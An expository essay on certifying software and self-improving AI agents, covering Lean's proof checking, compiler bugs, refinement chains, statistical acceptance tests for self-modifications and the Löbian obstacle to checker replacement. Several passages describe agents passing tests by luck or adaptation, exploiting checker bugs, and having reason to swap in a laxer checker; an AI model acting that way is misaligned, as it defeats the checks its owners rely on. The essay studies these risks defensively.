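Lean has a tool called comparator for this. The recipient writes a file that states the theorems without proofs, and the agent submits a file with the proofs. Comparator builds the agent's file inside a sandbox to protect the rest of the machine from harmful code, then exports the proofs and checks them outside the sandbox. It also compares the theorems in the two files, including every definition they use, and rejects any axiom the recipient hasn't permitted.

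The July 2026 kernel bug also got past comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Comparator has a stricter mode that runs several independently written kernels, which the manual recommends for proofs that may be malicious. Such audits are far from routine. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and a month later Xena noted that nobody had tested that code systematically.

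### From the proved code to the running program

A proof about source code does not rule out mistakes by the compiler. On July 30, 2023, attackers took assets worth tens of millions of dollars from Curve, an exchange whose programs run on the Ethereum blockchain. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) traces the theft to a compiler bug. The source code gave one shared lock to all the functions that move money, so that none of them could start while another was running, and a proof about the source code would have confirmed that this lock worked. But three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function its own lock. An attacker who received money partway through a withdrawal could therefore call the deposit function, whose lock was still open, and buy into the pool while its accounts were only half updated.

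A verified compiler such as CompCert closes this gap, as does translation validation of the compiled code. Baek instead proves theorems about the compiled bytes. An untrusted program proposes a way to read the bytes as a structured program, and Lean's kernel checks that reading against the bytes. The proofs rely on a formal model of the Ethereum machine that passes all 34,205 official tests involving only the rules in force since May 2025. The attack succeeds when the model runs the faulty compiler's bytes. Baek proves that the lock prevents the attack when the bytes come from a corrected compiler.

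AI agents wrote these proofs in fifteen days, building on an existing system. The slow part was making sure the theorems meant what they should. One theorem gives the exact amount of gas (fee units) that a certain kind of withdrawal uses. The formula matched all 3,748 comparable withdrawals in a stretch of 30,000 blocks, which is good evidence that the model agrees with the real machine.

Even Lean's compiled code can differ from the definition that a theorem is about. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. If a program requested one byte at an enormous position far past the end, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean's native evaluation lets a proof run compiled code and use the result as a fact. Trail of Bits could therefore prove that the same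 extracted string was both empty and not empty, and used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

Listing the axioms exposes the trick, because native evaluation adds its own axiom. But a program that called this function could have had a valid proof that avoided native evaluation and used only standard axioms, and the compiled program would still have returned the wrong text. Lean's developers have fixed the mismatch.

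The last step is to ensure that the machine runs exactly what the checker examined. The owner can build the program from the audited files, record a fingerprint of the result, and set the machine to run only a program with that fingerprint.

### What a chain of certificates guarantees

Suppose every change in a long series has passed its audit. What the series as a whole guarantees depends on what the certificates prove.

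If each version in a series is fully equivalent to the one before it, the last is fully equivalent to the first. The same is true of refinement, so a validator can check a compiler's passes separately. Refinement restricts version 2 only on inputs where version 1 does nothing undefined. On those inputs, version 2 can only do things that version 1 allowed, so it does nothing undefined either, and the next refinement applies to them too.

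Refinement can only narrow behavior. Suppose version 1 uses several threads and may list people of the same age in any order, while version 2 always lists them alphabetically. Version 3 can't list them by date of arrival, although version 1 allowed that, because it would not refine version 2. If nobody relies on the alphabetical order, the agent can instead prove that version 3 refines version 1 directly.

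Conditional equivalence can weaken over a series of edits. Suppose the first edit to `average` changes the result only for empty lists, the second only for lists with one number, the third only for lists with two, and so on. Each certificate proves that the versions before and after the edit agree on lists of all other lengths. After 1,000 edits, the certificates together no longer guarantee that the latest version matches the original for lists with fewer than 1,000 numbers.

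Keeping the same condition throughout prevents this, as long as each new version still satisfies the condition wherever the old one did. This holds automatically for a condition on the input, such as "the list isn't empty", but has to be proved for a condition on how the program runs. The contract system of Charalambous and colleagues includes such a proof for memory errors and similar faults.

Differential assertion checking only requires the new version to pass its own assertions wherever the old one passed, so a series of accepted changes can remove a safety property. Suppose version 1 asserts that an account balance never falls below 0. Version 2 deletes the assertion and changes nothing else, so it passes. Version 3 lets the balance go negative and also passes, because the assertion is gone. To prevent this, the owner has to keep the list of assertions fixed or approve every deletion.

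### Certificates that go out of date

Checking each version against a fixed safety policy or specification avoids a chain, but the rules can change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using tests instead of proofs. In its example, a program asks a service for permission before each protected action. A faster version stores the answer and asks again only when the user's access token changes, and it passes every test. Later, the service lets users delegate permissions to each other. A delegated permission can end while the token stays the same, so the faster version keeps acting after the permission has ended. The original program is still correct because it asks every time.

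The researchers had language models improve programs of this kind in 48 runs, each with an archive of earlier versions, and then changed the permission rules. When the search relied on old test scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 runs, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. When the search retested the archive under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed. Three of these programs still acted without permission on combinations of events that the tests hadn't covered.

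Keeping the current code after rejecting a change, as Axon does, is safe only if that code still meets the current rules. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while going back to the original restored safety. If no version meets the rules, the system should stop until one does.

### Adding up small chances of error

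Many changes have no proof. People usually have to test a new version of a coding agent to find out whether it solves more problems, and a bad version can pass a test by luck.

Suppose 100 proposed changes are all bad, and each faces an independent test with a 1% chance of passing a bad change. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep this chance to at most 5%, the owner can allow each test only a 0.05% chance of passing a bad change. This works even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance that at least one bad change gets through is never more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 100 × 0.05% = 5%.

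If nobody knows how many changes there will be, the allowance can shrink with each test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, suggest giving test number k the share

5% / (k × (k + 1)).

The first test gets 2.5%, the next about 0.83% and the hundredth about 0.0005%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

Stricter tests need more evidence. Say each test problem gives a score from 0 to 1, and a change raises the average score by μ. Wu and colleagues show that a simple test will accept the change with probability at least 1 − β if the number of problems, n, satisfies

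n > (2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where α is the allowed chance of passing a bad change. The table applies this to a change that raises the average by 0.02, with a 90% chance of acceptance.

| Test | Allowed error | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 5% | about 53,000 |
| One of 100 tests that share 5% equally | 0.05% | about 91,000 |
| The hundredth test in an endless series | 0.0005% | about 126,000 |

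Making the test a hundred times stricter increases the number of problems needed by less than three quarters, but detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many. Other kinds of test may need fewer.

These figures assume that every test uses a fresh sample of problems. If an agent sees its results and then faces the same problems again, it can adapt to them, and the stated chance of error no longer holds.

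A correct formal checker never accepts an invalid proof, no matter how many proofs it checks. But if the checker has a bug, a long series of changes gives an agent more chances to find the bug, and the checker may then accept an invalid proof each time the agent exploits it.

### Three rules for accepting an improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. The machine starts with axioms that describe its own code and hardware, its environment and its goal, along with a program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, once it has proved that

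expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

Utility measures how well the machine achieves its goal. The right side includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than both keeping the current code and waiting.

That guarantee is only as good as the axioms. The machine can reason about chance if the axioms assign probabilities to events. Wu and colleagues see the difficulty as obtaining a suitable model and proof for a complex learning system. No procedure can decide in general whether a rewrite is an improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems have replaced the proof with statistical estimates.

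For a narrow goal, part of such a proof is possible today. If the goal is for an Ethereum program to do the same work with less gas, an equivalence proof together with exact gas costs like Baek's would show that the new version is better, but not that switching to it now is better than searching longer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine requires no proof. A coding agent proposes a change to its own code, and the system runs the modified agent on a benchmark of programming tasks. The system adds the new agent and its score to an archive, and uses the scores to choose which agents to modify next. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a rise in score from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model.

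This method assumes that the benchmark measures what users want and that the scores aren't mostly luck. Suppose twenty identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. The highest of their scores will average about 59% by luck alone. One safeguard is to choose an agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Darzi and colleagues did this with a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 145 tasks not used to choose them, the chosen agents solved 64.0%, while the starting agent solved 57.4%. The gain was probably real, but the tasks all came from one benchmark.

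Old scores are a problem here too. The 48 runs in the permission experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for managing its archive.

The Statistical Gödel Machine, from Wu and colleagues, allows a limited total chance of error. For each proposed change, the system:

1. freezes the new version, the current version and the scoring rule;
2. sets aside part of the error budget before it sees any results;
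3. runs both versions on a fresh sample of problems;
4. switches only if the evidence is strong enough for that part of the budget;
5. counts that part as spent, whatever the outcome.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a 5% error budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change raises the expected score. The theorem assumes that the scoring rule and the source of problems stay the same and that each test is valid. It doesn't guarantee progress, since a system that rejects every change also satisfies it.

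One experiment tested several rules on a program that computes integrals, in 2,000 simulated series of 40 rounds each. One rule accepted changes based on eight sample problems, and in 76.5% of the series it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. Some of these changes may have been harmless, because the count includes those that made no difference. In a short test with a real image classifier, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted one new version and rejected the next. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they provide little evidence about its error rate over a long series.

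### Why a checker can't vouch for itself

The Statistical Gödel Machine keeps its tests, data and error budget where proposed changes can't alter them. An agent that certifies its changes by proof may still have reason to replace its checker, because one that accepts larger steps makes later proofs shorter. Tests alone are weak evidence that the new checker is sound, because a checker that accepted everything would pass any test made of valid proofs.

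The ideal would be a proof that the new checker is *sound*, meaning that whenever it accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true. If the new checker uses the same logic as the old one, this amounts to a logic proving its own soundness. A logic that could do that would prove, among other things, "if this logic proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since it also proves that 0 is not 1, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

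A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 goes further. It says that a logic T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that T already proves. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A is true". Let T′ be T with the added assumption that A is false.
2. In T′, A is false, so it follows that T doesn't prove A.
3. If T′ contained a contradiction, T could prove A by showing that its denial is impossible. T′ can therefore conclude that it is itself consistent.
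4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent. Assuming that A is false thus leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves A.

This creates a problem for an agent that wants to hand over to a successor who will act only after proving an action safe. Before handing over, the agent wants to know that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same logic, the agent can establish this only for actions it has already proved safe itself, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

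A series of replacements can start with a strong logic and weaken it each time. Let logic 1 be logic 0 plus an axiom that logic 0 is sound, let logic 2 be logic 1 plus an axiom that logic 1 is sound, and so on. An agent that starts with logic 100 can be replaced 100 times in a row, and then the series has to stop.

### Replacing a checker relative to the old one

A more practical approach is to prove less. For every statement A, the agent shows that

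if the new checker accepts a proof of A, some proof of A exists that the old checker accepts.

This compares the two checkers without establishing that what they accept is true, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't rule it out. If the old checker's logic contains a mistake, the new checker inherits it but adds no new ones.

Milawa, a theorem prover, replaces its checker in this way. The project's page, *Milawa*, describes the first checker as simple enough for people to verify by reading it. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa replaces this checker with ten successively more powerful ones each time it starts. The first of the ten adds rules for combining logical statements, a later one accepts conditional rewriting as a single step, and the last accepts whole proof tactics. Each checker has to accept a proof that the next one is sound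 before Milawa switches to it. This sequence keeps the proofs to a manageable size, because each new checker can accept in one step what would have been a long proof for the one before.

All of this depends on the first checker, so Davis and Myreen verified it separately. They used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that 8,200 lines of machine code run the kernel correctly. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's. A reader now has to trust HOL4 and the formal model of the processor, as well as a 200-line C program that starts the system.

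Lean's verified checker con-leche also depends on an outside assumption. Its proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, and de Moura notes that it assumes this set theory is consistent. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (extremely large infinite sets) is. The proof therefore rules out programming mistakes in con-leche but can't rule out a flaw in the logic. Con-leche executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel when it checks Mathlib, so the extra assurance doesn't slow down checking.

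The old kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in the old kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. Checking the proof with other kernels reduces that risk if they are independent. Lean4Lean, another checker written in Lean, also had the July 2026 bug. De Moura explains that this was because its code for the relevant types was copied from the official kernel. The proof that Lean4Lean is correct hadn't yet covered that part, and trying to finish it would have exposed the bug. Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that the verification has already uncovered one soundness bug, and plans to use the project to justify future changes to Lean's kernel.

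A relative proof can't justify a stronger logic, because people add axioms to prove statements that the old checker would reject. If an agent proposes a new axiom, a person has to decide whether to believe it.
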